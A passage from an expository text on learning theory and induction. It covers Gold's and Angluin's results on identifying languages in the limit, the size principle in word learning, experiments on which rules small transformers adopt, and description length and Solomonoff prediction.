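4. Everything shown so far is also a legitimate start to a presentation of "all except 40". The learner must therefore guess "all except 40" at some later point, and when it does, the opponent shows 40 and picks another number to leave out.
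5. The opponent repeats this for ever.

The opponent shows each omitted number before it picks the next, so every integer eventually appears and the sequence is a complete presentation of the set of all integers. But the learner has guessed infinitely many times that a number is missing, so it has not settled on the right answer. If the learner instead refuses, at some stage, to guess that the omitted number is missing, the opponent keeps leaving that number out, and the learner fails on the set without it.

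A learner's rule determines its guess after every finite sequence of examples, so an opponent who knows the rule can work out the whole order of examples beforehand, without waiting to react to each guess.

This kind of learning has little to do with VC dimension, which governs how many labelled examples a learner needs to predict well. The collection containing the set of all integers and every set that omits exactly one integer has VC dimension 1, because none of its sets omits two integers. Yet no learner can identify every set in that collection from members alone. The finite sets have infinite VC dimension, but a very simple learner can identify them.

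### Tell-tale sets

In 1980 the American computer scientist Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which members alone are enough. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, state it in a form that amounts to the following. A learner can identify a countable collection (one whose sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) exactly when every set L in it has a finite subset T such that no set L′ in the collection satisfies

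T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

No candidate that contains all of T is a proper subset of L. Such a T is a *tell-tale set* for L.

The condition mentions only smaller candidates because examples cannot refute a guess that is too large. If a guess lacks some member of K, that member will eventually appear and refute it, but every example will agree with a guess that contains all of K and more. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, call the extra members "statistically invisible". A tell-tale set protects the learner against guessing too large a set, because once all of T has appeared, the learner can guess L knowing that the truth is not a smaller candidate inside it.

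A finite set is its own tell-tale set. If the candidates are all the integers and the even integers, {1} is a tell-tale set for all the integers, because 1 is not even. For any finite collection of candidates, you can form a tell-tale set for a candidate L by picking, for each smaller candidate inside L, one member of L that the smaller candidate lacks.

Some infinite collections of infinite sets also satisfy the condition. One such collection contains the set of multiples of 1, the set of multiples of 2, the set of multiples of 3 and so on. The set {6} is a tell-tale set for the multiples of 6, because any candidate that contains 6 contains all multiples of 6. The learner can guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. After 12 and 18 it guesses the multiples of 6, and if 27 then appears, it changes its guess to the multiples of 3.

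The set of all integers has no tell-tale set when the other candidates are the sets that omit exactly one integer. Any finite set T leaves out some integer n, so the candidate "all except n" contains T and lies strictly inside the set of all integers. Each of the other candidates does have a tell-tale set. For example, no candidate lies strictly inside "all except 5", because every other candidate contains 5, so even the empty set works as its tell-tale set. The collection is still unlearnable, because every set in it would need a tell-tale set.

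To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that L has no tell-tale set. The opponent shows members of L until the learner guesses L. Because the finite set of examples shown so far is not a tell-tale set, some smaller candidate L′ inside L contains all of them. The opponent then shows members of L′ until the learner guesses L′. It returns to L, starting with the earliest member it has not yet shown, and repeats the process. Every example it shows belongs to L, and every member of L eventually appears, but the learner keeps abandoning L.

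A learner that has access to the tell-tale sets can use Angluin's rule, which is to guess the first candidate in the list that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale set has appeared in full. Suppose K first occurs at position z in the list. After some finite time its tell-tale set has appeared, and from then on K always qualifies. Only finitely many candidates come earlier in the list, and each of them drops out for one of two reasons:

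- If an earlier candidate lacks some member of K, that member eventually appears and rules it out.
- If an earlier candidate contains K and more, then K is a smaller candidate inside it, so K does not contain all of its tell-tale set. Part of that tell-tale set never appears, and the candidate never qualifies.

After a finite time, K is therefore the first candidate that qualifies, and the guess no longer changes. A computer program also needs a way to compute the tell-tale sets, and their existence does not guarantee that there is one.

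Many collections that matter in practice fail the condition. One is the collection of *regular languages*, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, which are among the simplest languages that computer scientists study. The collection includes every finite set of strings and also some infinite sets, such as all strings made only of the letter a. This infinite set has no tell-tale set, because each of its finite subsets is also a candidate.

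### What counterexamples add

The difficulty disappears if the opponent shows both members and non-members and labels each example as one or the other. Gold proved that a learner can then identify K in any countable collection of candidates, provided that every possible example eventually appears. The learner guesses the first candidate in its list that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong candidate listed before K disagrees with K on at least one example, and the learner permanently rules that candidate out once the example appears. Since only finitely many candidates come before K, the learner reaches K after finitely many mistakes and keeps guessing it from then on.

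With the integers, one counterexample is enough to identify the missing number. The learner guesses "all the integers" until it sees a number labelled "non-member", and then guesses that only that number is missing. Given only unlabelled members, a learner following this rule would keep guessing "all the integers" even if the true set were "all except 5", because every member of that set is also an integer.

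Gold's proof works only if the candidate sets are countable, because it relies on K having a place in a list of them. If every set of integers is a candidate, even labelled examples are not enough to identify K, by the same counting argument that Belot applied to prediction methods.

### Producing new members without naming the set

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's rules but changed the task. The learner has to produce a member of K that the opponent has not yet shown, rather than name K. It *generates in the limit* if, from some finite time on, everything it produces is such a new member. All the candidates must be infinite, since otherwise the learner could run out of new members. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable collection, including those that no learner can identify.

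If the candidates are the even integers and all the integers, the learner can keep naming new even numbers and never be wrong. For the integers with one missing, their method amounts to going through the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, −3, 3 and so on, and naming the second number that has not yet appeared. If the learner has seen 0, −1, 1, 2 and −3, the earliest unseen number is −2, so it names 3. Suppose the set is "all except 5". Once everything before 5 in the order has appeared, 5 is always the earliest unseen number, so the learner always skips it. If nothing is missing, any unseen number is a correct answer. In both cases the learner eventually gives only correct answers, without ever finding out whether a number is missing.

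The general method looks for *critical* candidates, which contain all the examples so far and lie inside every earlier candidate that also contains them. Each critical candidate therefore lies inside the critical candidates before it. K eventually becomes critical and remains so, because an example eventually rules out each of the finitely many earlier candidates that do not contain K. After t examples, the learner considers the first t candidates and produces an unseen member of the last critical one. Once K is critical and among the first t candidates, the last critical candidate is either K or a subset of K, so all its members are correct answers.

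However, the learner may end up producing members from an ever smaller part of K. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a generator could also have *breadth*, meaning that its possible outputs eventually match the unseen members of K exactly. They proved that this is impossible for any collection that no learner can identify, at least when a program can check whether the generator could produce a given string. Such a check is possible for any system that builds text one piece at a time, as language models do. If the generator had breadth, the program would in effect provide the labelled non-members needed for identification. When the examples include real non-members, generation with breadth is possible for every countable collection.

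Requiring less than full breadth can make the task easier. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of tasks from generation to identification, including intermediate ones that require a generator to cover some fraction of K. For example, if K is the set of positive whole numbers, a generator that produces only the even numbers covers half of K. Some of these intermediate tasks are easier than identification, but others are equivalent to it.

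Generation can also fail when there are uncountably many candidates. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when generation is possible, with a computer-checked proof. The condition resembles Angluin's. Each candidate must have a finite set of its members, called a "witness", such that for any finite set of examples, the candidates that contain all the examples and whose witnesses are among them have infinitely many members in common. A tell-tale set must exclude smaller candidates, but a witness need not, because the learner only needs a supply of members that all the remaining candidates share. The collection of all infinite sets of integers fails even this condition.

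### Keeping several guesses

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari relaxed Gold's task in a different way. Their learner keeps a list of k guesses, and only one of them has to be right from some point on. Two guesses are enough when the target is either all the integers or all the integers except one. One guess is always "all the integers", and the other is "all except n", where n is the first number in a fixed order that has not yet appeared in the examples.

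If the candidates may lack up to two numbers, two guesses are no longer enough, because the opponent can repeat the trick with "all except 5" and the sets that lack both 5 and one other number. A learner that keeps "all the integers" on its list has only one guess left for these sets, and if it drops "all the integers", the opponent goes back to showing that set. Three guesses are enough. In general, candidates that may lack up to k numbers require k + 1 guesses, and if they may lack any finite number of integers, no fixed number of guesses is enough.

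The main theorem of Charikar and colleagues is that a learner can succeed with k guesses exactly when the collection can be divided into k parts, each of which a learner could identify with a single guess. Such a division is sufficient because the learner can run a separate learner for each part and list all their guesses. The proof that a division exists whenever k guesses are enough uses tell-tale sets at several levels. For two guesses, every set L in the collection must have a finite subset T such that any candidate that contains T and is a proper subset of L has a tell-tale set of its own.

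The class made up of the set of all integers and every set that leaves out exactly one integer can be split into two parts. The first part holds "all the integers" and "all except 0". In this part, {0} is a tell-tale set for "all the integers", because "all except 0" does not contain 0. The second part holds every other candidate, and none of these lies inside another.

When a learner has labelled examples and only wants to predict well, allowing it a list of k guesses does not let it learn any more classes, because it could test the guesses on more labelled examples and keep the best. Gold's learner has no such test. If its list contains "all the integers" and "all except 5", every further member of "all except 5" fits both guesses.

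### Pairs and traces

Labelled non-members remove the obstacle completely, which raises the question of how much weaker the information could be and still suffice. Li, Jiang and colleagues studied a learner that sees pairs of things and knows that each pair contains one member and one non-member, but cannot immediately tell which is which. Every member must appear in some pair.

These pairs can be less useful than plain examples. If the candidates are the even and the odd numbers, one plain example shows which is correct, but the pairs {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on fit both candidates, however many are given. Li and colleagues proved that pairs identify a collection exactly when every candidate has a tell-tale set and any two candidates overlap and together include everything, unless one contains the other. So when the data are free of errors, pairs never identify a collection that plain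 examples could not.

Errors can reverse the comparison. If the only candidates are the sets "all integers except n", an opponent allowed a single false example can show every integer, which is a legitimate presentation of every candidate. With pairs, every correct pair contains the missing number and every false pair lacks it. A learner can therefore succeed despite any finite number of false pairs by counting, for each number, how many pairs do not contain it.

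Another line of work gives the learner information about how each example qualifies as a member. *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace* (Peng, Saberi and Velegkas, 2026) proves that a learner can identify every language that a computer can recognise if each string comes with a complete record of the steps by which some machine accepts it.

Adding a small amount of information to each example can be enough to identify the language. In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) attach a number to the start of a string and to each point after a letter. The number counts the letters that could come next in some member of the language, plus one if the string up to that point is itself a member. Suppose the alphabet is a and b, and the candidates are "all strings" and "strings containing only a". In the language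 of all strings, aa carries the numbers 3, 3, 3. In the smaller language it carries 2, 2, 2, because b can never come next. If the smaller language is the correct one, the numbers on aa therefore rule out the larger one, whereas aa without numbers fits both. For an alphabet of k letters, k + 1 different numbers are enough to make every countable collection of languages identifiable.

The same researchers then reduced the extra information to a single yes-or-no mark at the end of each string. *Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification* (Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju, 2026) proves that these marks can be fixed once for every infinite language, and that a learner can then use them to identify the languages in any countable collection. It also proves that no explicit rule, in a standard mathematical sense, can assign the marks, even with any fixed number of different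 marks instead of two. In all these schemes, the marks depend on the language, so whoever adds them must already know something about what the language excludes. Gold's result doesn't apply because the marks give the learner information about non-members.

### Children and random examples

Gold studied this model partly to understand how children learn language. Children hear many sentences of the language around them. According to research that Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari cite, adults seldom correct children's ungrammatical sentences, and children do not always take in the corrections they get. Yet they learn to speak. Linguists and philosophers have often cited Gold's theorem to support the view that children are born with knowledge that restricts the grammars they consider.

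The theorem supports only part of that view. If children learn exactly the right language from its sentences alone, whatever order they hear them in, then the class of languages they can learn must satisfy Angluin's condition, which the class of regular languages does not. But this does not show that the restriction is specific to language, or that it takes the form of inborn grammatical rules. The class also doesn't have to be small. There are infinitely many finite languages, yet they are easy to identify from examples, because identifiability depends on how the languages in a class contain one another.

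Parents do not choose the worst possible order of examples for a particular learner, as Gold's opponent may, but presenting examples at random does not by itself remove the difficulty. Angluin considered examples drawn independently from a source that gives every member of K some chance of appearing and never supplies a non-member. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* that exactly the same collections are identifiable in this setting as with an opponent. Kalavasis and colleagues strengthened Angluin's negative result by showing that, for any unidentifiable collection and any learner, there is a set in the collection and a source for which the learner has at least a one-in-three chance of guessing wrongly infinitely often.

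Random sampling alone does not show whether a missing integer belongs to the set. If 40 has not appeared after a million random draws, it may not be a member, or it may be a member with a probability of one in a billion. Random sampling prevents an opponent from controlling the order of the examples, but the learner still does not know how often each member appears. If the learner knew that 40, as a member, would have at least a one in a hundred chance of appearing on each draw, its absence would be strong evidence against membership, since the chance of missing it in a thousand draws would be less than 0.00005. The objection about worst cases therefore succeeds only with a further assumption about how often members appear. That assumption may be reasonable for speech, but it does not follow from random sampling.

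Random examples do make a less demanding goal achievable. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju consider a learner that only has to name a candidate containing nearly everything the source supplies. If the source supplies exactly the members of some candidate, a learner can achieve this for every countable collection of candidates, and its expected error falls almost exponentially with more examples. But if the set of all possible strings is a candidate, the learner can meet the goal immediately by naming it, just as a child could accept every English sentence by accepting every string of words, without having learned English.

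It is also possible that children do not solve Gold's problem. A speaker needs to produce correct new sentences, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem shows that this does not require identifying the language. A speaker who must also judge whether other people's sentences are correct needs something closer to breadth. Children hear sentences in situations that help show what the sentences mean. The results on traces suggest that this extra information could matter a great deal, though nobody has shown that it works like the marks in those proofs.

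Unlike a child, the learner in Gold's model remembers every example, which makes its task easier in that respect. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues show that a learner that remembers only its latest guess can fail to identify a collection of just three languages. For any finite collection, though, such a learner can settle on a set that differs from the right one in at most finitely many members.

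## How the choice and variety of examples narrow the possibilities

Someone is thinking of a class of whole numbers between 1 and 100, and gives 16, 8, 2 and 64 as examples. All four are both even numbers and powers of two, and further examples such as 4 and 32 would not rule out either class. Most people would still guess powers of two. This is reasonable if the examples were chosen at random from the class, because four random even numbers would very probably include one that is not a power of two, such as 38 or 70. Gold's learner could not reason this way, because its opponent could show the members in any order.

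### The size principle

Suppose a class has s members, and each example is an independent random draw in which every member is equally likely. The probability of drawing any particular member is 1/s, so the probability of a particular sequence of n examples is

(1/s)ⁿ,

or zero if one of the examples is not in the class. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call this the *size principle*. Among the classes that contain all the examples, a smaller class gives them a higher probability, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

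There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and fifty even numbers up to 100. The example 16 has a probability of 1/6 under powers of two and 1/50 under even numbers, so it favours powers of two by about 8 to 1. The four examples together favour them by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1, if the speaker can repeat a number. If the speaker never repeats one, the ratio is (50 × 49 × 48 × 47) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3), or about 15,000 to 1.

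A Bayesian multiplies this ratio by the initial odds. A learner who initially considers "even numbers" a hundred times more probable than "powers of two" still prefers "even numbers" by 12 to 1 after seeing 16, but prefers "powers of two" by 48 to 1 after all four examples. The odds between "green" and "grue" never changed for the emeralds, because each observation had the same probability under both generalisations.

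The learner's predictions also become more certain. If the two classes are the only candidates and start out equally probable, the probability that 10 belongs to the class falls from 11% after one example to 0.02% after four.

The size principle still needs an inductive bias. The set {2, 8, 16, 64} has only four members, so it gives the examples a probability five times higher than the powers of two do. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if every possible set starts equally probable, the best candidate is always the one containing only the examples. A learner that averages over all the candidates does no better. Swapping 32 and 87 turns every set into a set of the same size, so the learner has to consider both numbers equally likely to belong. Xu and Tenenbaum's model of how people learn words restricts the candidates to a tree of nested categories, such as Dalmatians, dogs and animals.

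### Examples picked without regard to the class

Now suppose the learner picks numbers at random from 1 to 100, and a friend who has the class in mind answers yes or no. The chance of picking 16 is 1/100 whichever class it is, and the answer is yes in both cases, so the ratio is 1 to 1. If the next three picks are 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is still 1 to 1, and the preference for the smaller class has disappeared.

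Deliberately chosen examples can be just as uninformative. A learner who suspects that the class is the powers of two and asks about 8, 2 and 64 will hear "yes" three times, but would hear the same if the class were the even numbers. Asking about 10 would distinguish the two, because 10 is even but not a power of two.

If an assistant asks the friend about random numbers and passes on only those that got a yes, these are random members of the class, so the size principle applies again. The same four numbers can therefore favour powers of two by 4,800 to 1 or not at all, depending on how they were chosen, which can't be determined from the list. Psychologists call drawing examples from the class itself *strong sampling*, and picking them without regard to the class *weak sampling*.

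Strong sampling gives the learner evidence against a class that is too large, but that evidence is reliable only if every member of the true class was equally likely to appear. If a speaker has the even numbers in mind but tends to choose powers of two as examples, a learner who assumes equal likelihood will be misled into favoring the powers of two.

### One Dalmatian or three

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people learn words in this way. They told 22 students that a puppet spoke a different language and needed help picking out objects. The students saw one or three pictures labelled with a made-up word such as "fep", and then chose the other feps from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The three examples could be three Dalmatians, three dogs of different breeds, or three different animals. Other sets varied in a similar way, using peppers and other vegetables, or trucks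 and other vehicles.

The researchers also tested 36 three- and four-year-olds with toys, asking about ten toys one at a time. The table shows how often each group extended the word, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles. The labels use animals as the example.

| Examples of a "fep" | Adults: other breeds of dog | Adults: other animals | Children: other breeds of dog | Children: other animals |
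|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three dogs of different breeds | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

The adults were much less willing to call other dogs feps after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one, as the size principle predicts. A learner who only eliminates candidates would treat the two cases alike, because three Dalmatians fit every category that one Dalmatian fits.

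The children's results also count against the simpler explanation that people narrow a word's meaning because they have heard it more often. Children who saw one object heard it named three times, and those who saw three objects heard each one named once. Both groups therefore heard the word three times, and the difference in their results came from the number of objects. In an earlier version, children chose freely from all 24 toys and the results were noisier, with a fall from 31% to 13% instead of from 40% to 6%.

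In a further experiment, Xu and Tenenbaum varied who chose the examples. The experimenter named one object, then either named two more of the same narrow kind or asked the learner to find two more. Children who had to find them could win a sticker for getting both right, so they chose objects very like the first. Both groups therefore saw nearly the same three examples. Learners who had chosen two of the examples themselves applied the word more broadly, as they should if those examples were not random draws from the class the word names.

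That experiment had only 14 adults and 24 children. Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, tried to replicate it five times. All five results pointed in the original direction, but only two were statistically significant. Pooling all five with the two original results gave an effect of 0.53 standard deviations, compared with 1.49 in the original adult study. The largest replication, with a preset sample of 500 people, found an effect of 0.71. People probably do take account of who chose the examples, but much less strongly than the first study suggested.

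### Disputes over the three Dalmatians

The difference between one and three examples reversed when Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, showed the pictures one at a time for a second each. People extended the word to other dogs more often after three Dalmatians than after one. The researchers argued that seeing similar objects side by side makes people compare them and notice the details they share. On this account, perception and memory narrow the word's meaning, and people need not reason about how anyone chose the examples.

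Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran twelve experiments with 50 participants each and reproduced both findings. The order of the trials explained most of the difference. When participants saw the single-example trials first, three examples narrowed their choices by more than one standard deviation, whether the pictures appeared together or one at a time. When the three-example trials came first, the effect vanished if the pictures appeared together and tended to reverse if they appeared one at a time.

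Lewis and Frank suggest that someone who has already seen three green peppers treats the next one as a fourth example. This would explain why these participants choose narrowly on the single-example trials. But the order of the trials mattered just as much when the single pepper came with a new word, which should have signalled a new category. Lewis and Frank think participants may not have paid much attention to the words.

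Comparing different people avoids much of this problem. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) used this design with 511 participants in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, and found the narrowing with both sequential and simultaneous presentation. Caplan (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Word learning as category formation* and concluded that the number of examples and their timing have separate effects.

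The narrowing therefore seems to be real, but it does not show that people calculate anything like (1/s)ⁿ. According to *Learning words in space and time: Contrasting models of the suspicious coincidence effect*, a model based on interacting fields of simulated neurons reproduces both the original finding and its reversal. Caplan likewise notes that the narrowing is compatible with a range of mental processes.

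### Questions that fit two rules

The size principle can separate a small class from a larger one. It is no help when two rules turn every input in the examples into the same output. The best-known case comes from English grammar. A child who hears "The dog will bark" and "Will the dog bark?" could learn either of two rules for forming questions:

- *Word order*: move the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "will", "can" or "does") to the front.
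- *Syntax*: move the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front.

The rules agree on every sentence with only one auxiliary. They disagree on "The dog that can swim will bark". The syntactic rule gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while the word-order rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

The American linguist Noam Chomsky built his *poverty-of-the-stimulus* argument around this example. He held that a person may go through much of life without hearing a question that separates the two rules, yet children reliably follow the syntactic one. Since the sentences they hear fit both rules, Chomsky concluded that children are born disposed to consider only rules that refer to sentence structure.

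In a 1987 experiment, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama prompted three- to five-year-olds to ask such questions. The children made various mistakes, but none of them said anything like "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Critics of Chomsky have mostly disputed his claim about what children hear. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz argued in 2002 that questions that would reveal the correct rule are not especially rare in ordinary English.

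A child's chance of hearing a question that separates the rules depends on how rare such questions are. If one question in a thousand separates them, 3,000 random questions have about a 5% chance of including none. If only one in a million does, the chance of including none rises to 99.7%. A child who does hear one may still take it for a slip of the tongue.

Observations can favour one rule over another only if the two rules give those observations different probabilities. For rules that give each input a definite output, the examples must therefore include inputs on which the rules disagree. Ten million questions like "Will the dog bark?" do not meet this condition. Examples that are all powers of two do meet it under strong sampling, because a sample drawn from all the even numbers would be unlikely to leave out 38, 70 and every other even number that is not a power of two.

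If Chomsky is right about what children hear, his argument therefore shows that they learn the syntactic rule because of some inductive bias. Like Gold's theorem, it does not show whether the bias is inborn or specific to language. Hearing sentences that are not questions might also make one rule easier to learn.

### Eighty networks with the same lessons

Zhao, Qin and colleagues tested this last possibility on small language models in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026). They trained transformers on artificial English sentences, including statements paired with questions. Every question in the training data fitted both rules, and the researchers varied only the other sentences. Some had a clause in the middle, as in "The dog that can swim will bark", which encourages a network to track sentence structure. Others had the clause at the end, as in "The dog will chase the cat that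 can swim", which encourages it to rely on word order.

The researchers trained 80 networks in each setting. Networks in the same setting differed only in their *random seed*, a number that determines the starting values of the network's connections and the order of the training data. The researchers then tested the networks on statements that the two rules turn into different questions. A network that always follows the syntactic rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the word-order rule scores 0%.

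When sentences with a clause in the middle made up 10% of the varied part of the data, the average score jumped from near zero to about 80%. But some networks scored about 0% and most of the others between 80% and 100%, with few in between. Raising the share further changed how many networks learned each rule, but some still learned the word-order rule even at 100%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these sentences may have been too similar.

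Whether the scores formed two peaks also depended on the size of the network. With a share of 90%, three-layer networks formed a single group scoring around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The larger networks were more consistent individually, but still disagreed with one another. The data favored neither rule, so the random seed determined which one each larger network learned, just as the starting point determined which solution gradient descent found.

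The results are mixed for Chomsky's argument. They show that sentences other than questions can influence which rule a learner adopts, so a child's experience may still affect the choice even when revealing questions are scarce. But children do not split into two groups as the networks did, so either their experience is richer than the networks' training data or they have a stronger bias towards syntax.

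### Larger vocabularies and more contexts

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied a simpler choice between a rule and a surface regularity. Their networks saw three arbitrary words in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by two new words, and had to complete the same pattern. For example, "tea box" should continue with "tea" after "cup sun cup", but with "box" after "cup sun sun".

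In one version, half of the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B during training. A network could then solve every training problem by memorising each word's role, without comparing the words in the pattern. For example, a B word in third position was enough to identify the pattern as ABB. All the networks scored nearly perfectly on new problems of the same kind. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that the memorised associations gave wrong answers. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed this test, but networks with a larger vocabulary passed.

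The two solutions still agreed on the training data with the larger vocabulary, because every word kept a fixed role. The extra words must instead have changed which solution the networks found, probably because memorising thousands of roles takes longer than learning one comparison that works for any words. Variety can therefore help either by letting words appear in both roles, which gives examples that contradict the shortcut, or by adding more words, which makes the shortcut harder to learn.

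Li and Webb also looked inside networks trained on words without fixed roles. They replaced the average activity that marked one pattern with the average activity that marked the other, and counted how often the network's answer switched to match. A high rate suggests that the network represents the pattern separately from the words. The rate was 0% with 50 words, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. It was 95% with 100 words when there were ten patterns to learn instead of two.

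They took these measurements when each network first reached 95% accuracy. When they trained the small-vocabulary networks for much longer, the rate eventually rose sharply in those networks too, so the same data led to different solutions at different times. Each result comes from only three random seeds, too few to reveal a split like the one among the 80 networks. But the effect of vocabulary does not seem limited to transformers, since a simpler type of network showed the same pattern on the reversed-role test.

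Longer training does not always help. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) taught small transformers 100 "facts", each a pair of symbols that belonged together. The pairs appeared inside longer sequences of ten types, which could differ in the pair's position, the statistics of the surrounding symbols, or both. If a fact appears in only one type of sequence, the data fit both "b goes with a" and "b goes with a in sequences of this type".

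The networks eventually completed familiar combinations of fact and sequence perfectly, whether each fact appeared in one type of sequence or in nine. Networks trained with little variety could fail on new combinations, in ways that depended on how the sequences differed. When the position of the pair varied, networks that had seen each fact in only one or two types of sequence were slow to learn where to put the second symbol, or never learned it. When the surrounding statistics varied, their predictions of the other symbols got worse as training continued. In some settings, further training never restored the ability to recall facts in new sequences.

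The networks that failed had enough capacity to succeed. Behnia and colleagues took the layers that convert symbols into numbers and back from a network trained on varied data, and put them into a new network. The rest of the new network could then learn a solution that worked on new combinations, even from the data with little variety. However, networks usually took longer to learn facts that appeared in many types of sequence, and when training was short, an intermediate amount of variety gave the best results.

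## Simplicity as a way to choose among models that fit

When several models fit the same data, scientists and engineers commonly keep the simplest, a policy known as Occam's razor. Jeffreys recommended it without making clear what "simplest" means. Computer scientists have since defined simplicity precisely, in terms of the length of the shortest message that specifies a model.

### Description length

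Suppose a code gives every model its own message, written in bits (0s and 1s). The *description length* of a model is the number of bits in its message. No message may be the beginning of another, so that a receiver can tell where each message ends. With four models, the messages could be 0, 10, 110 and 111.

This rule limits how many messages can be short. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and write 0 for heads and 1 for tails, the tosses begin with a particular message of length L with probability 2^(−L). They cannot begin with two different messages, because one would then be the beginning of the other, which the rule forbids. The values of 2^(−L) for all the models therefore add up to at most 1. For the four messages above, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 is exactly 1, so shortening one message requires lengthening another. Description lengths therefore act like prior probabilities, giving a model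 with a message of length L the weight 2^(−L).

A short description makes good prediction likelier for the same reason that a small model class does. The standard proof appears in Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. The bound for finite classes divided the accepted risk δ of being misled equally among the models. Here a model of length L gets a share of δ × 2^(−L), and the shares still add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−εn), the earlier limit on a bad model's chance of fitting n examples, equal to the model's share gives

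ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model that fits all n examples has an error rate no higher than its own ε. For 10,000 examples and a δ of 1%, ε is 0.7% for a model of 100 bits and 69% for a model of 10,000 bits. The guarantee holds for any code, however odd, that the users fix before they see the examples, so it gives no reason to think that the truth is simple.

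### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff used computer programs as the messages in a method for predicting the next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. He assumed a universal programming language, one that can express every computation, and gave a program of l bits the weight 2^(−l). The prior probability of an opening x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x. The probability that the next digit after x is 1 is the share of this weight that belongs to programs whose output continues with 1.

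Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. Solomonoff prediction halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so if the programs are 20 and 35 bits long, the first gets 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times the weight of the second. The length of the shortest program that prints a sequence is the sequence's *Kolmogorov complexity*.

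Suppose that a program of K bits produces the true sequence. The programs that fit start with a total weight of at most 1, and their weight never falls below 2^(−K), because the true program always fits. Each time the method gives the correct next digit a probability of 1/2 or less, that digit rules out programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. This can happen at most K times. If the true program has 100 bits, the method makes at most 100 such mistakes, however long the sequence is.

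Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, state a more general bound. If pₜ is the probability that the method gives to the correct digit at step t, and w is the prior weight of the truth, then

Σ(1 − pₜ) ≤ ln(1/w).

This holds because the product of all the pₜ never falls below w, and 1 − p is never more than −ln p. With w = 2^(−K), the right-hand side is about 0.69K. If the source is random, like a loaded coin, no method can predict every digit, so the aim is to predict the probabilities accurately. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff later proved that the complexity of the source also limits the total expected squared error of these probabilities.

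If the true model is simple, it outweighs its rivals early because it starts with a relatively large share of the weight. A 20-bit program starts with about a millionth of the total, so its rivals are all gone once that total has halved twenty times. A million-bit program starts with so little that shorter programs can outweigh it for a very long time.

### Three objections and the replies

Program lengths depend on the programming language. Neth describes "gruesome" languages, named after Goodman's "grue", in which the program for ten zeros followed by ones is the shorter one. Defenders reply with the *invariance theorem*. A program written in one universal language will run in another with an interpreter in front of it, so switching languages adds at most the interpreter's length to the program for any sequence, and enough data will outweigh that constant.

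But the constant can be arbitrarily large. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves that for any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, a suitable choice of language can change the relative lengths of the hypotheses arbitrarily. If a change of language makes the true program 1,000 bits longer, the method may make 1,000 more mistakes, so the bound is useless to someone who will see only 500 digits. Muhlstein argues that description length gives no reason to dismiss gruesome languages as unnatural, because each kind of language, gruesome or ordinary, takes extra bits to describe in the other. On Muhlstein's account, what scientists, cultures and evolution have already learned shapes people's preferences. A preference for simplicity may then be a good guide, but it is justified by earlier evidence.

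The method also cannot be carried out exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Solomonoff thought it could still serve as a "gold standard" for methods that approximate it, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that this reply undermines the reply about the choice of language. The predictions of two exact versions of the method almost surely converge as data accumulate, but those of two computable approximations may not. By Putnam's argument, every computable method gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability, and the two can then move towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence. Requiring all approximations to exclude the same sequences would prevent this, but only by adding an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg (2026),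 in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that the advice to approximate the ideal is almost empty, because any computable method is an approximation for some choice of language and time limit.

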